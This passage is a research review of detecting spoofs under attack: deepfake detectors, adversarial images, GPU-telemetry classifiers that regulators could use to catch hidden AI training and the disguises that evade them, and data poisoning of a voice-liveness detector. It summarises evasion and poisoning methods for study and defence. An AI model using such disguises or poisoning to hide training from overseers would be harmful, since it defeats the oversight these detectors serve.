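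Retraining helped audio detection most, with AASIST rising to 0.91. The image detectors had far less data to learn from, and the best of them reached 69% accuracy, only slightly better than the 63% another scored by calling every image fake. The retrained detectors were also tested on fakes from the same year and the same sources as their new training data. The recovery figures therefore measure what an operator gains by catching up with current fakes, and next year's fakes may undo some of that gain.

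Most errors had no cause that a person could see or hear, but some did. Two of the published video detectors were 21 percentage points less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other videos. Retraining cut the difference to about 5 points. Even after retraining, though, the audio detectors were 18 points less accurate on clips with background music, a common addition to deepfakes, and missed many more of the fakes among them.

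The best commercial products were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure may be too high, because some of the labels depended partly on commercial detectors, the kind of product being tested. When labellers could not tell from sources whether a clip was fake, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

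Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, since their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. That comparison favours the humans, because the labellers could search for the original video, read fact-checkers' articles and leave out items they could not decide on, while a detector had only the file. But people mostly submit media they find hard to judge, so the collection is probably more difficult than an average day's posts.

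The results cover the fakes and products of 2024, but later work has not overturned them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) still relies on Deepfake-Eval-2024 for evidence about material in circulation. It also reports that leading detectors did little better than chance on a set of images that had fooled people, and that simple changes in picture quality defeated most open-source detectors on one benchmark.

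### Inputs optimised against a trained detector

A white-box adversary can calculate which small changes to an image will reverse the classifier's answer, instead of hoping that a new spoof will work.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories tried this on a task from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency reviews a lot of surveillance imagery, and a classifier could help by finding pictures of cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in uranium enrichment. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* explains that Sandia built Limbo, a dataset of real and computer-generated images, because public pictures of such objects are rare. The classifier recognises objects rather than fakes, but an inspected country that wanted to hide a cylinder would have the same reason to fool it as a traveller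 has to fool the gate.

Farley and Katinas, in *Deep Deception*, attacked a subset of the Limbo images with a well-known white-box method. A highly accurate classifier got every attacked image wrong, although the changes were invisible to the human eye. The attack also succeeded on pictures containing several objects. Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022), in *Deep Deception*, had earlier used the same method to stop a classifier from recognising a power station's cooling tower. These attacks left the classifier unchanged, so an inspector who checked it for tampering would have found nothing.

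Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a countermeasure that uses the Fourier transform to break an image down into coarse and fine patterns. Changes too faint to see in the image can noticeably alter the strength of these patterns, so the check can flag an attacked image before anyone trusts the classifier's answer.

In their summary, they report that the check can detect such attacks but mention no test against an attacker who knew about it. A white-box adversary can add a second condition to the search, requiring the altered image to have an ordinary mix of patterns as well. Researchers have already built attacks on speech recognition that mostly use frequencies present in the original recording, so filtering does not remove them. Until someone tests Sandia's check against the same kind of attack, its success shows only that it catches attackers who are unaware of it.

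The perfect success rate also assumes a powerful attacker, who had the classifier's parameters and could edit the image file directly. An inspected country normally controls what is in front of the camera, not the image files. If it could edit the files, it might simply replace them with pictures of an empty room. Changes that have to survive a camera or a loudspeaker are harder to make. Kamel and colleagues find that optimised changes to a recording work well when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail once someone plays the recording aloud. The large frauds they describe relied on ordinary voice clones, which don't need that access. In 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfaked executives.

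An attacker without the detector's parameters can tune a spoof against a stand-in model and hope that it also fools the real detector. In ASVspoof 5, seven of the 16 test attacks passed spoofed speech through an extra filter designed to fool a spoof detector, a speaker-recognition system or both. Among teams restricted to the official data, one such filter substantially raised the detection cost. The increase was much smaller with pretrained models, though filtered speech generally remained the hardest to detect. The attacks' contributors had used stand-ins of older designs, including AASIST and RawNet2, and had no access to the pretrained detectors that the teams later submitted. An attacker with such access would probably do better.

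An attacker can also query the real system. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked speaker-recognition systems that return a similarity score with each answer. Without any recording of the victim, they produced speech that the system accepted as the victim's in up to 91.65% of cases, using only 50 queries. An earlier attack under similar conditions had needed at least 10,000. These systems only judged whose voice it was, so a separate spoof detector might have caught the artificial speech. Still, the result shows that a service can greatly help attackers by returning a precise score when a yes or no would do.

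### Will broader training data close the gap?

The case for optimism rests mainly on pretrained models. In ASVspoof 5, they cut the best equal error rate from 8.6% to 2.6%, made the attack that had been hardest to detect one of the easiest, and greatly narrowed the gap in performance between filtered speech and the rest. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, retraining on more representative data brought open-source video and audio detectors close to the commercial ones, so Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may lie mostly in their training data. On this view, today's failures come from narrow datasets, and developers can keep adding microphones, languages and types of spoof until detectors meet few unfamiliar inputs.

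But adding training data does not reliably improve detection. Wang and colleagues trained one detector, built on a pretrained speech model, on different combinations of three ASVspoof training sets and tested it on 14 collections. With a single threshold for all the tests, the equal error rate was 15.2% after training on the ASVspoof 5 data alone and 12.7% when they added the 2015 data. It rose to about 14% with all three sets. On one collection, Codecfake, no combination brought the error below 21%.

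King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, thinks the usual approach of training on known fakes is part of the problem, because it specializes the detector to the programs that made them. He considers unseen methods of generation the hardest problem in the field. Finding a new cue also helps little if attackers can learn about it. One early detector checked for the small pop that a speaker's breath makes on a microphone, and King points out that a forger could add pops to synthetic speech. He expects developers to build speech generators specifically to evade detectors, and thinks misleading a detector will be easier than producing speech with no detectable flaws.

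The evidence partly supports both sides, because the gap has two causes. The ASVspoof 5 detectors did badly on recordings from 2015 and 2019, which no attacker had designed to defeat them. Differences in rooms, equipment and recording formats probably explain much of that failure, and wider collections should reduce it, as they did for diffusion-generated video. The other cause is that the adversary can search for whatever the detector still gets wrong. Broader data makes that search longer and more expensive, which may deter a petty fraudster, but it does not stop a patient attacker who can try many spoofs in private and needs only one that works.

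King sees more promise in *one-class* methods, which model genuine speech closely and treat anything that doesn't fit as suspicious. In 2025 such a detector had the best results on the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof tests, though its developers still used spoofed examples in training. Pretrained speech models have a similar advantage because they learn from large collections of genuine recordings. King adds that this holds only while those collections are free of synthetic speech. Synthetic speech could enter them by accident as more of it appears online, or an adversary could add it deliberately. Kamel and colleagues say few researchers have studied this form of poisoning in audio.

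Genuine speech is changing as well. Some newer audio codecs, the programs that compress sound for storage or transmission, use neural networks to rebuild the voice from the compressed data. These codecs leave traces much like those of speech synthesis, and recordings that had passed through one of them were among the hardest to classify in ASVspoof 5. A detector that relies on such traces will raise more false alarms as these codecs spread, even if forgers do not improve.

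## Retraining against an adversary who adapts

When a new kind of spoof gets past a detector, the developer can collect examples and retrain, and the adversary can then look for another spoof that works. One of the fullest records of such a contest comes from attempts to detect hidden AI training, where the spoof is a training run disguised as another kind of computing.

### Why a regulator would want to detect training

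Some AI rules depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Between October 2023 and January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also use computation thresholds. As *flop around and find out llm training workload size* points out, these laws rely on companies' own reports, and an international agreement can't assume that everyone will comply. Some proposals for an agreement would restrict large training runs but allow *inference*, which is running a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions. Both run on the same graphics processors (GPUs), so an inspector needs a way to tell which one a GPU is doing.

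A threshold also gives developers a reason to split up their training. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a large bank transaction to stay under a reporting limit. Cloud companies can add up the pieces only if they recognise each one as possible training.

A detector takes a record of a GPU's physical activity as input and tests whether that input is genuine, meaning that the GPU is doing the kind of work its operator claims.

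### What the classifier sees

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves, each taken once a second: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enter and leave. None of these readings reveals the model, its data or its code, which matters to companies with trade secrets.

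In each step of training, the GPU runs the model forward to get its outputs, runs backward to work out how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward run, so it lacks this repeating cycle. The classifier summarises a window of readings, typically 30 seconds long, in 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. Four hundred decision trees then vote on whether the window contains training.

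Simpler rules don't work well. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on one GPU, and in 101 of them the ratio of computation to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre hardware. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained on eight of the GPU models was at least 99% accurate on the ninth, but one trained on a single consumer model often did worse than chance on data-centre GPUs.

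### Five rounds of attack and retraining

In each of five rounds, the researchers devised new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier with examples of those disguises. In the fifth round, the attacker had white-box access, meaning they could examine the fourth round's classifier.

After retraining, the classifier caught 100% of spoofs that used strategies in its training data. The researchers also left one strategy at a time out of training and tested the classifier on it.

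| Round and general class of disguise | Caught by the classifier from the round before | Caught after retraining without that strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1: manipulating how busy the GPU appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2: using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3: presenting training as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4: combined disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4: disguises across several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
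| 5: white-box disguises | 6–100% | 43–87% |

(In round 1, the earlier classifier had seen only ordinary work.)

The study's headline accuracy of 98.2% covers all the ordinary and disguised runs. The classifier was tested on runs it had not seen, but its training data could include other runs that used the same disguise, so the figure mostly measures performance against known tricks. In the held-out tests, mean accuracy was 95.2% over the 18 families of strategies that did not use the classifier's internals, and 92.2% over all 20.

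Even 95.2% is too optimistic if the evader can choose a strategy, because the classifier caught the most successful of those 18 families only 59% of the time. As in the ISO/IEC example, a good average can hide one strategy that often works.

The held-out test is also easier than facing a new kind of disguise, because the training data still include other strategies from the same round. When the third round's disguises first appeared, the existing classifier caught about half of them. With related disguises in its training data, it caught at least 87%. A regulator facing a new kind of disguise has no related examples to train on, at least until someone discovers the trick and collects some.

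Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found a similar pattern with a different sensor. They clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. Their classifier was 97% accurate on ordinary work with language models absent from its training data. After they added disguised examples, it caught three of four strategies left out of its training data at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the language model. New disguises were harder for the classifier than new language models, since it caught 86% to 100% of the fourth kind when it had trained on all four strategies but not on the language model.

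Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that raised detection of the fourth strategy to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule for that strategy, we can't infer from this result how well the detector would handle a fifth.

Disguises spread over several GPUs did badly against Rahman and Tajdari's retrained classifier. They attribute this to the large amount of data that GPUs must exchange when training one model together, which gives the classifier more evidence. This is encouraging, since large training runs need many GPUs. But the study used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and nobody wrote low-level GPU code to disguise the work.

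### What a 3% false-alarm rate means

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a single GPU that did no training would cause about 88 false alarms a day (2,880 × 0.0306). A data centre with 10,000 such GPUs would cause about 880,000.

As at the border gate, most flags would be false if training were rare. About 97% of the study's flags were correct, but just over half of its windows contained training. If only 1% had, about 25% of the flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

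A regulator might investigate only when the classifier flags at least three out of five consecutive windows, rather than after every flagged window. If the classifier's errors were independent, they would trigger an investigation less than once a day on each GPU, but still thousands of times a day across the data centre. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest program that resembles training may do so for as long as it runs.

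Retraining against evaders can move the errors onto honest operators. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to his own. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training and inference shared a GPU, but it also flagged every window of *prefill*, the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt. The version trained without disguises flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the three runs. Waiting for repeated flags would not help an operator whose prefill is always flagged as training.

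Combining windows helps catch weak disguises. The most successful white-box family in Rahman and Tajdari's study had a detection rate of 43%. If detections were spread evenly over a day, a GPU using such a disguise would be flagged more than 1,200 times, compared with 88 times for an honest GPU. If the classifier instead always caught some runs and always missed others, watching for longer would add little.

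### Can an evader hide the energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that evasion has a physical limit. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given text uses roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it. An evader can move the extra energy use around or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it. They expect energy to become a more important cue as evaders learn to suppress the others.

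A power meter doesn't measure how much text the GPU has processed. If inference takes e joules per word, training on n words takes about 3ne joules, and so does inference on 3n words. The energy total therefore exposes hidden training only if the inspector also knows how much legitimate work the GPU did. The study's results also don't show that total energy revealed the training. In the version of the classifier intended for real use, the stage that separates training from inference ignores absolute power levels and relies on patterns over time.

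Seferis and Fist make the related argument that disguise can only add activity, so a training run that needs a great deal of computation, speed and bandwidth will exceed any thresholds set below those needs. This is true, but a large inference service can exceed them too. Seferis and Fist accept the extra false alarms and propose that regulators inspect the doubtful cases, arguing that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models.

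Even an inspector who knows how much honest work was done can't simply subtract its energy, because the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty could conceal. In simplified form,

hidden operations ≤ [ (r_high − r_low) × declared operations + U ] / r_hidden.

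Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy a declared operation might use, r_hidden is the lowest energy a hidden operation might use, and U is the uncertainty about other energy use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On an Nvidia A100, declared operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, and hidden ones took as little as 0.51. In the worst case, someone reading a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because some formats run faster than others. It is an upper limit that real schedules may never reach. In an experiment, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of a machine's capacity without raising the energy total, though the hidden work was simple arithmetic rather than training.

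The limit falls to 0.059, about 6% of the machine, under much stricter conditions. The inspector has to repeat the declared work on trusted hardware and know the monitored chip's clock speed, and the hidden work has to use at least as much energy per operation as the AI computations the researchers measured. Inspectors currently have no way to check the clock speed without trusting the operator.

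These fractions matter because an evader may be willing to train slowly. Seferis and Fist put a typical large training run at about 100 days and assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months. They would consider a rule effective if it forced evaders to take three years or more, since the field would have moved on by then. For a 100-day run, an evader limited to 6% of each machine would need about four and a half years, while one who could use 41% would need about eight months. Both figures assume the same number of machines, and an evader with more could finish sooner.

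A patient evader could accept the slowdowns that have been measured for disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp's four strategies cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would stretch 100 days to between 140 and 330. Rahman and Tajdari call such slowdowns economically unviable at the largest scale, but they did not measure them and list their size as a question for future work. A company racing its competitors might well give up, but a government that wanted the model for military use might accept the delay.

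Slow training gives the inspector more time to notice a pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a whole facility's power supply. Large training runs alternate about once a second between computing, which draws a lot of power, and communicating, which draws less. Their program follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. When the runs were not disguised, it caught at least 96% of them from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

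Only one of the eight classes of disguise tested defeated the program, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training experiments, the disguise did not slow the machines down, but it made the model learn less efficiently, which raised the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. However, all the power data were simulated, and honest work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

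### Should the evader be assumed to know the classifier?

Rahman and Tajdari call their fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. That description fits a cloud company monitoring its customers, because the company doesn't have to show them how its detector works.

Under a treaty, by contrast, each state that lets a rival's instruments into its data centres will want to know what they record and whether their software could produce a false accusation. If every state must be able to inspect the detector, every evader is a white-box adversary from the start, without having to steal anything. Kimpson and colleagues assume this in their simulated-facility study, where the operator knows the program, its settings and its alarm threshold.

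The treaty partners could still keep some things secret, such as which machines the inspectors will check and when. That makes it harder to time a disguise around an inspection, but it doesn't help against a disguise that works all the time.

The 43% to 87% detection rates in the last row of the table come from a newer classifier that the attacker had never examined. Against the fourth round's classifier, which the disguises were built to defeat, detection fell as low as 6%. If white-box access is normal, the higher rates are the wrong ones to rely on, because a treaty partner could examine the newer classifier too and design a sixth round against it. Rahman and Tajdari say more white-box rounds are needed to find out whether classifiers become generally harder to beat or whether an evader who can examine the classifier can always win.

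### Recognising the declared work instead

An inspector can avoid some of this contest by checking that a GPU is doing its declared work instead of trying to recognise training. Kimpson's detector does this with a one-class method, like those King favours for speech. The operator declares what the GPU will be doing, the inspector records the current it draws during that work, and the detector later flags anything that doesn't resemble the recordings. The detector needs no examples of disguised training, and an evader has to imitate the declared work closely, not just look unlike training.

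Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one GPU running a small language model. A detector trained only on idle time and the two stages of inference (reading prompts and generating text) flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in each of five groups of disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms during busy periods.

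None of the disguises had been adapted to this detector, and the margin was thin. The alarm threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that most resembled honest work had windows scoring as low as 0.658. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reverses the method by using training as the reference. A verifier fitted only to power readings from Llama training runs scored Qwen training runs as similar and inference as more distant. That could help a developer prove that a declared training run took place, but the experiment used one GPU and had no adversary.

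### Corrupted recordings

Rahman and Tajdari ran every workload themselves and did not poison their training data, so their labels were correct. They also assumed that the operator could not forge the GPU's readings, an assumption that would require protected hardware. The adversary affected the classifier only through which of its strategies the training data covered.

No study of hidden AI training seems to have tested a classifier trained on telemetry with false labels. Kimpson's experiments with corrupted reference recordings come closest. An operator who runs some AI training while the inspector is recording "declared work" in effect gets that activity labelled as honest in the classifier's training data.

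Kimpson's detector uses two sets of recordings. It learns what declared work looks like from the first set and uses the second to set the alarm threshold at a level that 5% of that set's windows exceed. If training makes up more than about 5% of the second set, the threshold rises to the level of the training scores. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones reduced detection of the best-hidden run from 100% to zero.

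Corrupting the recordings the detector learns from took more effort in some cases. When Kimpson added 50 windows recorded during model training to 680 honest ones, the detector missed all ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) but still caught all of a lighter kind that changes fewer parameters. To hide the run that had been hardest to detect, about 60% of the windows had to come from model training.

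The detector didn't raise more false alarms on declared work in either case, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings the detector learned from but kept it in those used to set its threshold, the detector missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms.

Inspectors can test for such failures by running some training themselves and checking that the detector flags it. Undisguised training would have been enough to expose the idle-time mistake, because that detector flagged only 0.17% of it. The same test would have missed the problem with the 18 added windows, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training even though it missed the best-hidden run completely. Inspectors therefore have to test with training that resembles the declared work as closely as an evader's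 would.

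## Poisoning that lowers accuracy overall

Kimpson's corrupted recordings hid certain training runs from a detector that otherwise seemed to work. Other adversaries may settle for making the detector so inaccurate that it misses a large share of spoofs. The damage depends on how many training examples the adversary controls, whether the adversary can choose which ones to corrupt, and how the developer trains the detector.

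### How mislabelled spoofs move the boundary

Suppose the software at the border gate scores each picture from 0 to 10 for shine and for flatness. The agency has eight live faces, which average 2 on both scales, and eight photographs, which average 6 on both. It trains a simple classifier that averages the scores in each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearer average. The *decision boundary*, which separates the pictures the gate accepts from those it rejects, lies halfway between the two averages, where shine and flatness add up to 8. Two of the photographs have totals of 9 and the other six have totals of 12 to 14, so the gate rejects all eight.

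A gang now gets four more photographs into the training data under the label "genuine". They are blatant fakes that score 8 on both scales, and they make up 4 of the 20 training examples, or 20%. On each scale, the average of the pictures labelled genuine becomes

(8 × 2 + 4 × 8) / 12 = 4.

The average of the pictures labelled spoof stays at 6.

| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
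| Average labelled "genuine" (shine, flatness) | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Average labelled "spoof" (shine, flatness) | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Total at the boundary | 8 | 10 |
| Original photographs that pass | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The gate would still reject the four planted photographs, which each total 16. But they pull the "genuine" average towards the spoofs, so the gate accepts less obvious spoofs. If the scales had no upper limit, a single photograph scoring 20 on both would pull the average just as far.

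*Label flipping* is a simpler attack that changes the labels but not the pictures. Random flips do little harm. If someone swaps the labels of two average live faces and two average photographs, a quarter of the original 16 labels are wrong. The class averages move to 3 and 5, but the boundary stays at 4, halfway between them.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why this holds more generally. A classifier disagrees with a training label either when the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or when the classifier is right and the label is wrong. If every label has the same probability η of being flipped, then on average

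share of labels it disagrees with = η + (1 − 2η) × its true error rate.

As long as η, the fraction of labels flipped at random, is below one half, a classifier with fewer true errors also disagrees with fewer labels. A training method that minimises disagreements will therefore still find a good classifier if it has enough examples. The number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so training takes about 2.8 times as many examples when 20% of the labels are flipped, and 100 times as many when 45% are.

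An adversary who can choose which labels to flip is much more dangerous. Suppose one kind of spoofed print makes up 20% of the training pictures. By relabelling just over half of those prints, or little more than 10% of the data, the gang makes "genuine" the majority label for that kind. A classifier that follows the majority will accept every such print, so it errs on 20% of all inputs. Diochnos constructs an example like this in which the error is nearly twice the share of labels the adversary changed.

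The developer may not notice the poisoning during training. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), deep networks can fit even completely random labels with no errors on the training data. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

### What no learner can guarantee

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much poison any training method could withstand. In their model, each training example has probability η of coming from an adversary, who can write both the input and the label. The other examples are honest, and the learner can't tell which are which. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if

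η ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

If an adversary controls a share η of the training examples, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), the ratio of poisoned to honest examples. If the adversary controls 20% of the examples, this limit is 20/80, or 25%.

The proof describes two worlds that produce the same training data. Diochnos gives a simplified version that applies to the border gate. Suppose a quarter of the pictures there are very glossy and the rest are ordinary. In world A, the glossy pictures are genuine and show sweaty travellers, while in world B they are spoofs made with photographs. In both worlds, the adversary fills its 20% of the training data with mislabelled glossy pictures.

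| Training examples | World A: glossy pictures are genuine | World B: glossy pictures are spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 80% × 75% = 60% | 80% × 75% = 60% |
| Glossy, labelled "genuine" | 80% × 25% = 20%, all honest | 20%, all from the adversary |
| Glossy, labelled "spoof" | 20%, all from the adversary | 80% × 25% = 20%, all honest |

The learner gets the same mixture in both worlds, so it can't tell them apart. A classifier that accepts glossy pictures errs on 25% of inputs in world B, and one that rejects them errs on 25% in world A. More computing power or more examples from the same source won't help. The theorem requires only that the learner can't rule out either of two rules that agree on some inputs and disagree on others.

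The 25% figure applies to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. A classifier that labeled each glossy picture by coin toss would get about half of them wrong in either world, for an error of 12.5%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a learner whose error comes as close as desired to this halved limit, which earlier work had shown no learner can beat. The improvement would not help much at the gate, because a gang whose photographs pass half the time can try again.

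The limits are worse if the adversary sees an honest dataset and picks which 20% of it to corrupt. Suppose glossy pictures now make up 40% of all inputs and the adversary relabels half of them. The training data again contain 60% ordinary pictures, 20% glossy ones labelled "genuine" and 20% glossy ones labelled "spoof", but a learner that guesses wrong about glossy pictures now misclassifies 40% of inputs. Blanc proved that randomised answers can lower this limit to 30%, but no further unless the learner is given the frequency of each kind of input in advance.

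| Share the adversary controls | Limit if chance decides which examples it controls | Same, with randomised answers | Limit if it picks the examples | Same, with randomised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 30% |

### How real data differ from the worst case

The proof depends on one very common kind of input whose true label nobody checks. Blanc points out that in practice there is little reason not to memorise the correct labels of such inputs. For example, the border agency could pull aside a few people with glossy faces and learn the correct label for such faces. When no single input is that common, a classifier that gives fixed answers can do about as well as a randomised one.

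The theorem describes the best possible learner, but ordinary training methods can do far worse. In *Resilient Linear Classification*, Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) studied classifiers with straight-line boundaries, including the support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They proved that for some datasets, altering one training example can make an SVM misclassify every unaltered example of a class. The cause is the same as in the shine-and-flatness example, where one extreme picture can shift the average a long way. Classifiers that minimise the number of training errors can withstand more altered examples, but an adversary who controls half of one class's examples can defeat any of the linear methods in the paper.

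In experiments, the damage varies widely across datasets. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best available attacks against SVMs, adding 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Test error rose by less than 4 percentage points for distinguishing certain pairs of handwritten digits, about 9 points for pictures of dogs and fish, and more than 30 points for Enron, a collection of spam and ordinary email. The Kearns and Li limit at that ratio is only 3%.

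*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) found a similar spread across datasets for logistic regression, another common linear method. A poisoning budget of 5% lowered mean accuracy by 1.4 points on medical biopsy data, 13.2 on banknote data and 26.0 on spam.

Suya and colleagues trace most of the variation in harm to three properties of the data. Poisoning does less harm when the two classes are far apart, when the examples within each class are similar, and when the adversary has little room to submit extreme examples. All three matter at the gate. If no photograph had a total near 9, moving the boundary from 8 to 10 would have let none through, and a scale that stops at 10 limits how far one photograph can shift the average.

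Spoof detection is probably one of the tasks more vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. Forgers try to make their spoofs resemble genuine inputs, which reduces the distance between the two classes, and the many ways of making a spoof increase the variety within the spoof class.

### Two attacks on a voice-liveness detector

Jamdar and Belman tested poisoning in two studies on VoicePop, a spoof detector that relies on the breath pops King thinks a forger could imitate. Sounds such as "p" produce these pops, and a loudspeaker reproduces them less clearly. VoicePop measures how strong the pops are and how sharply the sound changes around them, and uses an SVM to decide whether the speaker is live. Its developers reported 93.5% accuracy against replayed recordings in a test with only 18 people.

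Jamdar and Belman (2025), in *SyntheticPop*, rebuilt the system because its developers had not published their code. They trained it on 2,580 genuine and 22,800 spoofed recordings from ASVspoof 2019, and assumed a white-box adversary who could alter the training data. Their attack adds artificial pop-like noise to some of the spoofed training recordings, so that the classifier learns a misleading association. They summarise the results as 69% accuracy under normal conditions, 37% after label flipping and 14% after SyntheticPop, with a poisoning rate of 20%. Kamel and colleagues repeat the 69% and 14% figures in their survey.

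That comparison is misleading because the two detectors had different training data. To save time, Jamdar and Belman ran the poisoning experiments on a smaller, balanced training set with 2,580 recordings of each class. Without poison, the detector trained on this set was 37.52% accurate, which is the baseline they use in their detailed results. Poisoning lowered its accuracy by 23.5 points, to 14.01%. The other 31.8 points of the drop come from the change of training set.

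The word "balanced" describes only the training data. Every accuracy figure fits the same evaluation set of 7,355 genuine and 63,882 spoofed recordings. After SyntheticPop, for example, the detector caught 4.12% of the spoofs and accepted all the genuine recordings, so its accuracy was

(0.0412 × 63,882 + 7,355) / 71,237 ≈ 14.0%.

Nearly nine in ten of these recordings are spoofs, so accuracy mostly measures how often the detector labels a recording a spoof. The last column below weights the two classes equally by averaging the share of spoofs caught and the share of genuine recordings accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

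| Detector | Missed-spoof rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Average over the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set, no poison | 31.3% | 25.5% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
| Balanced set, no poison | 60.6% | 79.1% | 37.5% | 30.2% |
| Balanced set, label flipping | 61.0% | 78.7% | 37.2% | 30.2% |
| Balanced set, SyntheticPop | 95.9% | 0% | 14.0% | 52.1% |
| Always answers "spoof" | 0% | 100% | 89.7% | 50% |
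| Always answers "genuine" | 100% | 0% | 10.3% | 50% |

A program that called every recording a spoof would have been more accurate than any of these detectors. The unpoisoned detector with balanced training was also worse than guessing. It accepted 61% of the spoofs but only 21% of the genuine recordings, so reversing its answers would have improved it. SyntheticPop made it accept almost every recording, which raised its average accuracy over the two classes from 30.2% to 52.1%.

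Jamdar and Belman also report an attack success rate of over 95%. This is the share of spoofs the poisoned detector missed (95.9%), but the unpoisoned detector already missed 60.6%. The results are harder to compare because the thresholds differ: 0.61 for the full training set, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0.48 after label flipping. Jamdar and Belman suspect, but could not confirm, that the unpoisoned detector did badly because VoicePop's developers built it to catch replays, while the evaluation data include synthetic speech.

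The 20% poisoning rate is ambiguous too. In the 2025 study's summary, it is a share of the training dataset, but in the description of the experiment, it is a share of the recordings labelled "spoof". In the balanced set, 20% of the spoofs is 516 recordings, or 10% of all the training data. The 2025 study also doesn't mention relabelling these recordings, whereas the later study describes the same attack as changing their labels to "genuine". An adversary needs more access to change labels than to supply recordings.

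In the follow-up, *Pop Goes the Verifier*, Jamdar and Belman (2026) try to make the poison harder to notice. SyntheticPop adds noise throughout a recording, which leaves an obvious pattern. The new attack uses a speech-synthesis program and puts pops only where a human speaker would make them. With the same balanced training set and a stated 20% poisoning rate, the detector's accuracy was 25.66%. It missed 81.7% of spoofs and rejected 10.5% of genuine recordings.

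Plain synthetic speech without added pops did slightly more damage, lowering accuracy to 23.61% and raising the missed-spoof rate to 84.3%, so the pops didn't make the attack stronger. Jamdar and Belman argue that the pops help hide the attack, but their only evidence comes from looking at plots of the sound. They did not test the attack on human listeners or against any defence. The new recordings scored 0.53 on a statistical measure of resemblance to human speech, compared with 0.57 for plain synthetic speech, 0.59 for SyntheticPop and 0.74 for real speech.

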